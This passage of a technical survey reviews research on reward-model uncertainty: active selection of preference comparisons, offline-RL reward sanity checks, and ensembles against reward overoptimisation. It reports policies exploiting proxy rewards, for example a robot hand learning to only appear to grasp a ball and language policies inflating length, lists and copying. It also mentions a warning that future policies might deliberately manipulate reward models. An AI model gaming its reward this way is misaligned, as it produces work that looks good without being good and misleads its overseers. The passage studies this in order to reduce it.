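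In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their reward model has 100 heads with prior functions. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and infomax selects the pair to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched the win rate of one trained by offline RLHF on 200,000 comparisons, all between responses from the starting policy. The win rate is how often a simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred a policy's responses to the starting policy's.

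Uncertainty accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that updates the reward model and policy together but selects pairs at random. It did much better than offline RLHF, and adding uncertainty improved the results further. The 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons given in the abstract is extrapolated from fitted curves.

Infomax worked here even though it lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. This may be because the policy was improving throughout. If most of its 16 responses are already fairly good, infomax has fewer chances to waste comparisons on bad ones.

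#### A last-layer Laplace method

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin used a Laplace approximation to select comparisons. One response in each pair is the best under a random draw from the posterior. The other is chosen by a score with a mixing weight $\alpha$. The score favours strong responses at $\alpha=1$ and selects the response whose chance of winning is most uncertain at $\alpha=0$.

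The first test was to find the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem with a narrow curved valley, using only comparisons between points. The baseline was preferential Bayesian optimisation, which models the hidden function with a Gaussian process. In two dimensions, the Laplace method's final error was on average 44% lower than the baseline's. In ten dimensions, the baseline ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the Laplace method completed all 4,000.

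That failure reflects the implementation more than it reflects Gaussian processes. A set of 650 comparisons involves at most 1,300 points. A 1,300 by 1,300 kernel matrix takes up about 14 megabytes, and the machine had 13 gigabytes of memory. Computation time for Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of points, but it shouldn't be prohibitive at this size.

The language test used Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, and an existing reward model in place of human raters. The baseline was RLHF with randomly selected pairs. After 1,400 comparisons, the best setting ($\alpha=0.5$) predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly, against 56.1% for the baseline, averaged over three runs. All five values of $\alpha$ beat the baseline. After 3,500 comparisons, in a single run, the best setting ($\alpha=1$) reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for the baseline.

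The baseline did slightly worse with more than twice as many comparisons, which suggests that noise is large relative to some of these differences. The best setting in the larger experiment also did not use the score for uncertain rivals, though it still sampled from the posterior to pick the first response. The language test gave both methods the same number of comparisons, so it did not directly measure how many labels could be saved. It evaluated the reward model's accuracy but not the final policy.

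### When informative comparisons make worse policies

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, evaluated both the reward model and the policy. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models wrote one response each. An ensemble of heads estimated the responses' rewards and uncertainties, a selection rule picked a pair, and a large language model judged which response was better. Melikidze and colleagues trained a new reward model on these comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2. Separately, they trained a policy directly on the comparisons with DPO. The reward model and the policy both started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

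The table shows the improvement over that starting model. The policy score is the average of four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 in the policy score or 0.02 in the reward-model score.

| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
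|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen against small Qwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are selection methods from earlier work on bandits. MaxMinLCB uses pessimistic estimates to find a strong response and the rival most likely to beat it. All three methods produced worse policies than random selection, even though Infomax's reward model was at least as good as the one trained on random pairs.

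Melikidze and colleagues introduced double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB to select pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one posterior draw with the worst under another. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one response beats the other. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons outperformed policies trained on 60,000 comparisons selected at random or by the older bandit rules. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset.

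In Melikidze and colleagues' explanation, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB find good responses but then compare them with other good responses. DPO trains the policy to make the winner more likely than the loser, so the policy learns little when the two are nearly equal and the judge's choice is noisy. It learns more from pairs that clearly differ in quality, because the judge's choice is less noisy.

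Uncertainty may contribute little to the policy gain. Always preferring a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one gave the highest policy score, without any judge or uncertainty estimate. However, this shortcut produced a poor reward model and did much worse with IPO or SimPO instead of DPO, while the two new rules remained among the best with both. The comparison can't isolate the effect of uncertainty because it doesn't include a rule that picks the responses with the highest and lowest mean reward and ignores the ensemble's disagreement.

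Double Thompson sampling saved nine-tenths of the comparisons in 2024 but lost to random selection in 2026 because the experiments used the comparisons for different tasks. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 100 responses from one language model. This requires telling good responses from slightly better ones, so the reward model needs comparisons between two strong candidates. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the correct response among clearly wrong ones, and DPO needs examples of what to avoid as well as what to imitate. How well random selection, infomax and double Thompson sampling performed against other methods also depended on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, random selection and double Thompson sampling did well once the dataset was large.

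*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested another selection rule in online DPO, where the current policy generates the candidate responses. The rule selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then filters the response pairs by their difference in reward. With equal labelling budgets, it gave no consistent advantage over random selection. Asghari and colleagues also drew candidates from the current policy and did find a benefit, but they measured disagreement between reward heads rather than the policy's uncertainty. A policy can be uncertain simply because a prompt has many good answers, in which case a human comparison would add little.

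## Control tasks with few labelled episodes

Exact Gaussian processes are practical when there are only a few dozen labels. Researchers were using them as reward models on real robots by 2014, well before anyone tested uncertainty estimates on language reward models. In simulated control tasks, the true reward is a known function, so researchers can measure exactly how good a policy is.

### Gaussian processes on real robots

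In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. The robot made 150 grasps in each of three trials. A Gaussian process predicted an expert's numerical rating of each grasp from the forces at the fingertips, and the policy was trained on the mean prediction.

After every 15 grasps, the system decided whether to ask the expert for ratings:

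1. It picked the grasp most likely to beat the best one rated so far.
2. If the expert had already rated that grasp, it asked for nothing more until the next batch.
3. Otherwise it compared the standard deviation of the predicted reward with the estimated standard deviation of the label noise, and asked for a rating only if the ratio was above a threshold $\lambda$.
4. After each new rating, it refitted the Gaussian process and searched again.

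The ratio compares epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier example, with one episode labelled at $x=0$ and a noise variance of 0.1, it is 0.95 at $x=0$, 2.6 at $x=1$ and 3.2 at $x=3$. Daniel and colleagues set $\lambda=3$ on the robot, so only an episode at $x=3$ would qualify for a rating.

The robot learned good grasps in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. A hand-written reward based on total finger force also taught it to lift the box, but not to keep the box in its original orientation. In the trial with 27 ratings, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. The robot could no longer repeat its good grasps, so it tried others that produced unfamiliar forces, and this triggered many more rating requests. An uncertainty estimate should have this effect when a policy leaves the labelled data. However, this happened in only one trial, and the shift was caused by a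 broken joint rather than by the policy searching for overrated grasps.

The choice of inputs to the reward model mattered a good deal. In a simulated reaching task, a Gaussian process that predicted the reward from five measurements of the arm's position led to a good policy within 50 ratings, whereas Bayesian optimisation, which modelled the reward as a function of the controller's 100 parameters, did not. Daniel and colleagues also compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, but they didn't measure calibration or test another way of estimating uncertainty.

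Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used comparisons instead of ratings. They therefore had to approximate the posterior and used Laplace's method, so their model combines two of the families compared here. Ten people taught a robot a form of mini-golf with eight targets, after each person had privately given the targets different scores. The reward depended on the speed and angle of the shot. Each method got 15 comparisons per person.

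| Reward model | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Most informative | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 0.74 | 6.9 |

Each person answered only five test questions, so 0.74 means 37 correct predictions out of 50 and 0.62 means 31. Two models with the same accuracy produced shots that people rated quite differently. A linear reward is always highest at the edge of the range of speeds and angles, so the robot chose an extreme shot even if the person preferred a target in the middle. Accuracy is an average over many comparisons, whereas the robot's shot depends only on where the predicted reward is highest.

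In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues also reported the log-likelihood of test preferences, which penalises confident errors and so partly reflects calibration. They did not report a calibration error, and they compared the Gaussian process only with the linear model.

### Asking about the reward or about the policy

Tasks with many inputs usually need a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained policies for eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons of one- to two-second clips for each task. The reward was the average of an ensemble, with each member trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. Disagreement between the members determined which pairs people saw, but it did not lower the reward.

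Christiano and colleagues call this selection rule a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse in some tasks. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better. People kept judging the policy's latest behaviour, which stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Fresh labels reduce the need for an uncertainty penalty.

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) explain why asking about the most uncertain rewards can waste questions. Suppose a robot collects food and has two plausible routes. Both pass the cherry, neither reaches the pear, and they differ only in whether the robot gets the apple or the corn. The robot may be very uncertain about a person's opinion of cherries and pears, but that opinion can't affect the choice of route.

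Their method uses Thompson sampling to find candidate policies, one for each reward function drawn. It then takes the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, and asks the question that would reduce this uncertainty most. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ hold how often the two policies visit each state, and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the rewards, the variance of the difference in return is

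$$(f_1-f_2)^\top\,\Sigma\,(f_1-f_2).$$

States that both policies visit equally often cancel out of the formula. It also includes the covariance between rewards, so it depends on the joint predictions that mattered in the bandit experiments.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method with a Gaussian process on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the estimated regret after 20 ratings of short clips.

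| Choice of clips | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most informative about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most informative about the policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies fixed at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Selecting clips to reduce uncertainty about the reward was no better than selecting them at random, even with a Gaussian process. Using the posterior to distinguish between policies cut regret by more than three-quarters. The resulting reward model was accurate where the choice of policy depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall. A run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods.

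Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural network and a last-layer Laplace approximation, and gave it 1,400 comparisons on each of eight standard simulated tasks. On average, it learned faster than random selection. It clearly beat random selection on Hopper, a one-legged robot, did about as well as it on Walker2d, a two-legged one, and did worse on HalfCheetah, a running robot that can't fall over. The tasks, feedback and training algorithm all differed from those in the corridor experiments, so the results don't show whether the Gaussian process or the Laplace approximation gave better uncertainty estimates. Lindner and colleagues didn't report calibration error for either.

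Two other studies also found limited benefits from selecting queries by uncertainty. In *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning from teachers with different priorities, picking the most uncertain pairs gave a modest gain, and random selection recovered most of the achievable return. The amount of behaviour each query covered mattered more. *RENEW* (2026), which concerns world models that predict the results of actions, suggests that such gains may be weak because a model trained from scratch is about equally uncertain everywhere, which leaves no basis for choosing one query over another. If the model has already learned from recorded data, its uncertainty is concentrated where those data were sparse. This can't be the whole explanation, since the mini-golf robot also started from scratch and learned more from selected comparisons than from random ones.

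### Recorded data and the constant-reward test

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared ensembles directly with dropout. Their policies learned entirely from recorded behaviour, mostly from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets:

1. Draw a few pairs of short clips from the dataset, get a preference for each pair, and train a reward model.
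2. Find the pairs about which the reward model is most uncertain, get preferences for them, and continue training. Repeat for several rounds.
3. Use the reward model to give a reward to every recorded step, of which there may be a million.
4. Train a policy on these steps by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded actions and never tries new ones.

The maze experiments started with five pairs and added one per round. The HalfCheetah experiments started with 50 and added ten per round. The true reward determined the preferences.

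Before comparing the methods, Shin and colleagues checked whether the rewards in step 4 mattered. They replaced every true reward with zero, or with the average reward in the dataset, and trained policies by advantage-weighted regression (AWR). If $J_{\text{true}}$, $J_{\text{avg}}$, $J_{\text{zero}}$ and $J_{\text{rand}}$ are the returns from the true reward, the average reward, zero reward and a random policy, the loss is

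$$\frac{\max\big(J_{\text{true}}-\max(J_{\text{avg}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}}),\,0\big)}{J_{\text{true}}-\min(J_{\text{avg}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}})}.$$

Using the average reward in place of the true reward lowered the return by 20% or more on only 5 of 17 datasets. The other 12 are nearly useless for comparing reward models, because a model that had learned nothing would have done almost as well as a perfect one. On one of them, a Hopper dataset, the average reward gave a slightly higher return than the true reward (1,193 against 1,152).

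The algorithm itself explains part of this. AWR trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with each action weighted by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R-V}{\tau}\right),$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V$ is the expected return from that state and $\tau$ is a constant. If every reward is zero, both $R$ and $V$ are zero and every action has a weight of 1. The policy then simply copies the data, which works well if an expert produced them. A constant positive reward can even convey information, because episodes differ in length. With a reward of 1 per step, a robot that falls after 100 steps earns 100 and one that stays upright for 1,000 steps earns 1,000.

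#### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) also trained policies on random rewards and on the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards did better than both the recorded behaviour and a policy that copied it. A few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

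Their explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic about situations missing from the data because they can't find out what would happen there. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the given reward without leaving the recorded states and actions. In the Hopper data, recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time has to keep the robot upright, and the reward has little further effect on its behaviour.

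Wrong rewards did much more harm on datasets recorded from many different policies, because a policy can stay within such data and still behave well or badly. Policies trained with wrong rewards also failed to improve on imitation in most HalfCheetah datasets, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps and so its length gives no information. The harm also depends on the algorithm. In Shin and colleagues' tests on one of the HalfCheetah datasets, replacing the true reward with the average reduced AWR's return only from 4,138 to 3,935. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data, the return fell from 5,603 to 1,145.

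Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control. An offline algorithm that keeps the policy within the recorded data also makes it harder to study how policies exploit reward models. The policy can't reach overrated behaviour outside the data, whether or not the reward model is uncertain about that behaviour. A good result may then be due more to this restriction than to the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

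### Ensembles against dropout

Shin and colleagues used seven networks for the ensemble and 30 random masks for dropout, which they applied only to the last layer. They tried two ways of choosing queries with each. Disagreement picks the pair of clips with the most even split between networks or masks favouring each clip. Information gain also depends on how strong the preferences are. If two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the first clip is better, the vote is split and the answer would provide about 0.53 bits of information. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the vote would still be split, but the answer would provide only 0.0003 bits.

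The table shows results for the five tasks that passed the constant-reward test, averaged over three random seeds. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. The first column of scores is for the better of the two constant rewards.

| Task | Constant reward | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
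|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Traffic merging | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot kitchen | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat dropout disagreement on all five tasks, but some tasks are stronger evidence than others. On HalfCheetah, AWR earned a return of only 11 even with the true reward, while CQL earned 3,141 from the same data. The ensemble's score of 113.7 and dropout's 84.4 correspond to returns of about 52 and −35, a tiny difference compared with CQL's return. On the traffic task, the two methods were less than three points apart. In the kitchen, both dropout methods scored below a constant reward, so their learned rewards were worse than none. The medium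 maze is the clearest case for ensembles, because a constant reward fails there and ensembles led dropout by 34 points.

The evidence that ensembles beat random queries is weaker. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that ensemble disagreement outperformed random queries on all five tasks, but in their results random queries did better on the traffic task by 21 points. They also report an interquartile mean, which gives the best and worst of the three runs less weight than the middle one. By that measure, the ensemble's lead over random queries in the medium maze shrinks from 15 points to less than one, so a single bad run probably accounted for most of the 15-point lead. The ensemble still leads dropout on all four tasks for which they report this mean.

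A small test with people gave similar results. Six participants each labelled 100 comparisons in the medium maze, and each method used 15 of them. The average return was 119.8 with random queries, 117.3 with ensemble disagreement and 105.8 with dropout disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. The ensemble beat dropout for every participant. Shin and colleagues think random queries did well because a pool of 100 comparisons left little to choose from.

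Dropout's poor results could have two causes. Selecting pairs by dropout variance may have produced uninformative comparisons, which would fit the evidence that this variance depends only loosely on where the labels are. The ensemble also had seven reward networks, while dropout had one, so it might have produced better rewards from the same pairs. Training both kinds of model on identical comparisons would have separated these effects, but Shin and colleagues didn't do this.

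The ranking also changed with the policy algorithm. With CQL, dropout disagreement scored 102.3 in the small maze and ensemble disagreement scored 54.8, but in the medium maze dropout scored 1.6 and the ensemble 33.1. Shin and colleagues read their CQL results as favouring dropout overall, and suggest that query selection interacts with policy training in complicated ways. Some of this interaction may be noise, since the results vary so much and come from three seeds.

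#### Accurate rewards and poor policies

Shin and colleagues also measured how well the reward models predicted preferences between held-out pairs. The table compares this accuracy with the AWR scores for the two tasks where both figures come from the tenth round of queries.

| Query method | Medium maze: accuracy | Policy score | Traffic: accuracy | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.6% | 71.6 | 84.1% | 110.1 |
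| Ensemble, disagreement | 78.3% | 86.4 | 88.1% | 89.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 82.4% | 71.0 | 86.1% | 92.1 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 79.5% | 52.6 | 88.4% | 86.2 |
| Dropout, information gain | 75.6% | 44.4 | 89.3% | 84.2 |

On the traffic task, the policies rank in exactly the reverse order of their reward models. In the medium maze, choosing queries by dropout disagreement instead of at random raised accuracy by 11 points but lowered the policy score by 19. This may be partly because success in the maze depends on reaching one particular place. A reward model can rank most pairs of paths correctly and still assign its highest reward to the wrong place.

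Shin and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether it would have predicted the policy scores better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes calibration in a comparison on 12 control datasets. Its method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in a 200-dimensional subspace of the reward network's weights. The baselines are an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and a sampling method for the last layer. It trains its policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the offline algorithms that sometimes did well on wrong rewards in Li and colleagues' tests, so a constant-reward control matters here too.

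### Penalising uncertain rewards

In all these experiments, uncertainty affected which labels the reward model received. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used it to lower the rewards themselves. They had 50 episodes with known rewards and a larger set without any. Ten reward models learned from the labelled episodes and then predicted rewards for the rest. The basic version of their method, provable data sharing, labels each step with

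$$\hat r=\max\{\mu-k\sigma,\ 0\},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. With $k=0$ this is ordinary reward prediction, and with a very large $k$ every uncertain step gets a reward of zero.

Their theory assumes that both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Suppose there are $N_0$ labelled and $N_1$ unlabelled steps, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each set covers the best policy's behaviour. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the policy's shortfall is at most

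$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{B}{\sqrt{N_0C_0}}.$$

Unlabelled data shrink only the first term, because they show how the environment responds to actions but contain no information about the reward. Halving the second term would take four times as many labels of the same quality.

In the experiments, Hu and colleagues replaced the mean with the lowest of the ten predictions, which for Gaussian predictions is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. They also set $k$ automatically. If the average reward is 3.0 in the labelled data and the average prediction is 2.7 in the unlabelled data, then $k=25\times0.3/3.0=2.5$. If the unlabelled data appear better than the labelled data, $k$ is zero. This rule has a weakness, because a reward model that overrates the unlabelled data also makes them appear better, which removes the extra penalty.

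The table shows some of the results, averaged over five seeds. The policies come from IQL, and higher scores are better.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | All labelled zero | Plain prediction | Penalised prediction | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | Medium, 0.4 million steps | 57.3 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 67.4 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
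| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Medium | Medium, 0.6 million steps | 74.8 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

Penalised prediction beat plain prediction in nine of the ten settings with these two robots, though some of the gaps were small relative to the variation between seeds. It did worse than zero rewards on Hopper when the labelled data came from an expert and the unlabelled data from a random policy. On four robot-arm tasks, it averaged 119.1 against 105.5 for plain prediction, and nearly all of the difference came from the drawer-opening task.

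These gains are hard to interpret because penalised prediction matched or beat the true rewards (last column) in all ten settings with Hopper and Walker2d. When the labels came from random behaviour and the unlabelled data from an expert, even plain prediction beat the true rewards by 45 and 80 points. True rewards contain no errors for a policy to exploit, so removing reward errors can't explain an improvement over them. Hopper and Walker2d are also the robots on which Li and colleagues found that policies could do well with wrong rewards. The penalty may therefore have helped by changing how conservative the offline algorithm was.

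Hu and colleagues' proof uses an uncertainty formula of the same form as last-layer Laplace, but they tested an ensemble, which the guarantee doesn't cover. *UBP2* (2026), which uses reward uncertainty for planning, has a similar gap. Its guarantee relies on Gaussian process bounds, while its implementation treats ensemble members as approximate posterior samples.

When new labels are available, a bonus for uncertainty can replace the penalty, as in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025). Its training loss also pulls the average predicted standard deviation towards a target value, so the overall level of uncertainty is partly a design choice. The estimate would be well calibrated only if the target were chosen correctly.

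## Experiments on exploited reward errors: ensembles

In the offline control tasks, the algorithm often kept the policy so close to the recorded data that even wrong rewards did little harm. A language policy generates its own responses, so it can reach any that the reward model overrates unless a KL penalty or early stopping prevents it. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested whether ensembles reduce this exploitation. Their policies are tiny by 2026 standards, but later studies use much of their experimental design.

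### The gold-reward design

Observing exploitation requires a true reward for every response the policy writes during training. Gao and colleagues use a gold model to provide it. The gold model also labels the proxy's training pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. It then scores the policy's responses while best-of-n sampling or PPO optimises the policy against the proxy alone.

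Gold scores require only computation, so researchers can collect thousands of them during an experiment. This let Gao and colleagues choose their best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then test its prediction at $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). Aouad and colleagues note that the same rise and fall in true reward appears with methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

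The design can't reveal a mistake that the gold model shares with the proxy. The gold model was trained on human choices, so if people choose responses that merely look right, both models will reward them, and the gold score will rise as the policy learns to produce them. Gao and colleagues cite the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their gold and proxy models were also all GPT-3 networks, and they say that correlation between reward models is one reason the results might not carry over to real judges. A falling gold score is therefore good evidence that a policy is exploiting the proxy, but a steady score is weaker evidence that it isn't.

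It is unclear whether the results would carry over to larger policies. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer hold once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

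### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues rebuilt this design with public models in 2023. Their policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences from the AlpacaFarm project. The starting policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in random seed.

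Gao and colleagues' labels contained no noise, whereas human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time. Coste and colleagues therefore also trained proxies with 25% of the labels flipped. Random flips are probably easier for an ensemble to handle than human errors, because they mostly make its members noisier, which averaging or pessimism can partly offset. People's mistakes probably favour certain kinds of answers, such as longer or more confident ones, and every member would learn the same bias.

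With best-of-n sampling and the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three scoring rules (mean, worst-case and variance-penalised) beat the average single reward model. The gain in final gold reward was up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the zero point of the reward scale, so they are hard to compare with other studies. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no overoptimisation even at $n=12{,}500$, the largest value tested.

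Mean scoring led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. If one of five members overrates a response by five points and the other four score it correctly, the mean rises by one point. The minimum doesn't rise as long as at least one member scores the response correctly.

Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate under PPO. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring only reduced it. Adding a penalty of $\beta=0.01$ eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed $\beta=0.2$, twenty times as much, and the policy then lost a significant amount of gold reward.

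It is surprising that such a small penalty was enough. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward that is half a point too high multiplies a response's weight by $e^{2.5}\approx 12$ at $\beta=0.2$, but by $e^{50}\approx 5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.01$. The optimal policy under the smaller penalty could therefore still produce almost nothing but overrated responses. PPO had probably not come close to that policy when training stopped after 3,000 steps. The combination prevented overoptimisation up to that point, but might not have done so with longer training.

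The disagreement between the proxies suggests how the variance penalty helped. With noisy labels, the variance between them rose by a factor of about 2.5 when PPO optimised the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$. The penalty therefore kept the policy among responses on which the proxies roughly agreed.

Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring still gave worthwhile gains with the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, which were nearly as large as the policy. The ensembles also improved on single models across the dataset sizes tested, so their benefit adds to the benefit of more labels.

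Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would help as much if judges kept labelling the policy's latest responses. Fresh labels should help by themselves. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues gives a final gold reward of

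$$d\,(\alpha-\beta'\log d+\beta'\log k).$$

Four stages instead of one would add about $1.4\,\beta' d$. This is a prediction from the fitted curve, which they didn't test.

### Separate pretraining and shared errors

Coste and colleagues' five proxies all started from the same pretrained network, and Gleave and Irving had suspected that sharing one makes ensemble members too similar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for each task and size.

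This made it possible to compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble have different pretraining seeds. The members of a fine-tune ensemble share one pretrained network, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues.

The experiments used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), answering users as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and summarising news articles without contradicting them (XSum/NLI). The labels for the first two tasks were human preferences. For XSum/NLI, the reward model learned from a separate dataset to predict whether one text follows from another.

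On ordinary held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task performed similarly. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses selected for high reward. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of $n$ responses, then scored that response with the others. Reward models with a different pretraining seed from the first gave it significantly lower scores than those with the same seed. Models from one pretrained network therefore share some of the errors that best-of-$n$ selects for, and larger models do too.

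The extra diversity led to better policies, though the gains were modest. With best-of-n on TL;DR and the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time for the average single model, 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble. The search was fairly mild, since the largest $n$ was 64 (about 3.2 nats), compared with 8.4 nats for Coste and colleagues.

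PPO moved the policies much further from their starting point and produced clear overoptimisation. This was most common with single reward models, but it also occurred with many fine-tune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, it occurred only when the reward models were the smallest size. Coste and colleagues had found better results for fine-tune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the reward during a single run. The use of real human preferences may also have mattered.

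Those results come from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the responses using a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on that data. Its comparisons also favoured ensembles over single models, but showed more overoptimisation under PPO than the T5 results did. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxies can apparently miss some of the errors the policy exploits, and the same may be true of gold models.

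The choice of scoring rule mattered little. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR, which Eisenstein and colleagues attribute to higher variance between members. Higher variance would also explain why pessimism helped most with noisy labels in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Disagreement is worth penalising when each member has large errors of its own, but it gives much less information about errors the members share.

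#### What the policies exploited

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for sharp differences between the trained policies' responses and the preference data. They found the same differences in policies trained on single ensemble members and in policies trained on the average of a pretrain ensemble.

| Task | Preference data | After PPO on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | About 8% of answers contain lists, whether preferred or rejected | About 50% contain lists |
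| TL;DR, length | Preferred summaries are slightly longer | Summaries are twice as long |
| TL;DR, copying | Preferred summaries copy slightly more from the post | The longest sequence shared with the post doubles |
| XSum/NLI | No preference pairs | Summaries become shorter and omit more numbers |

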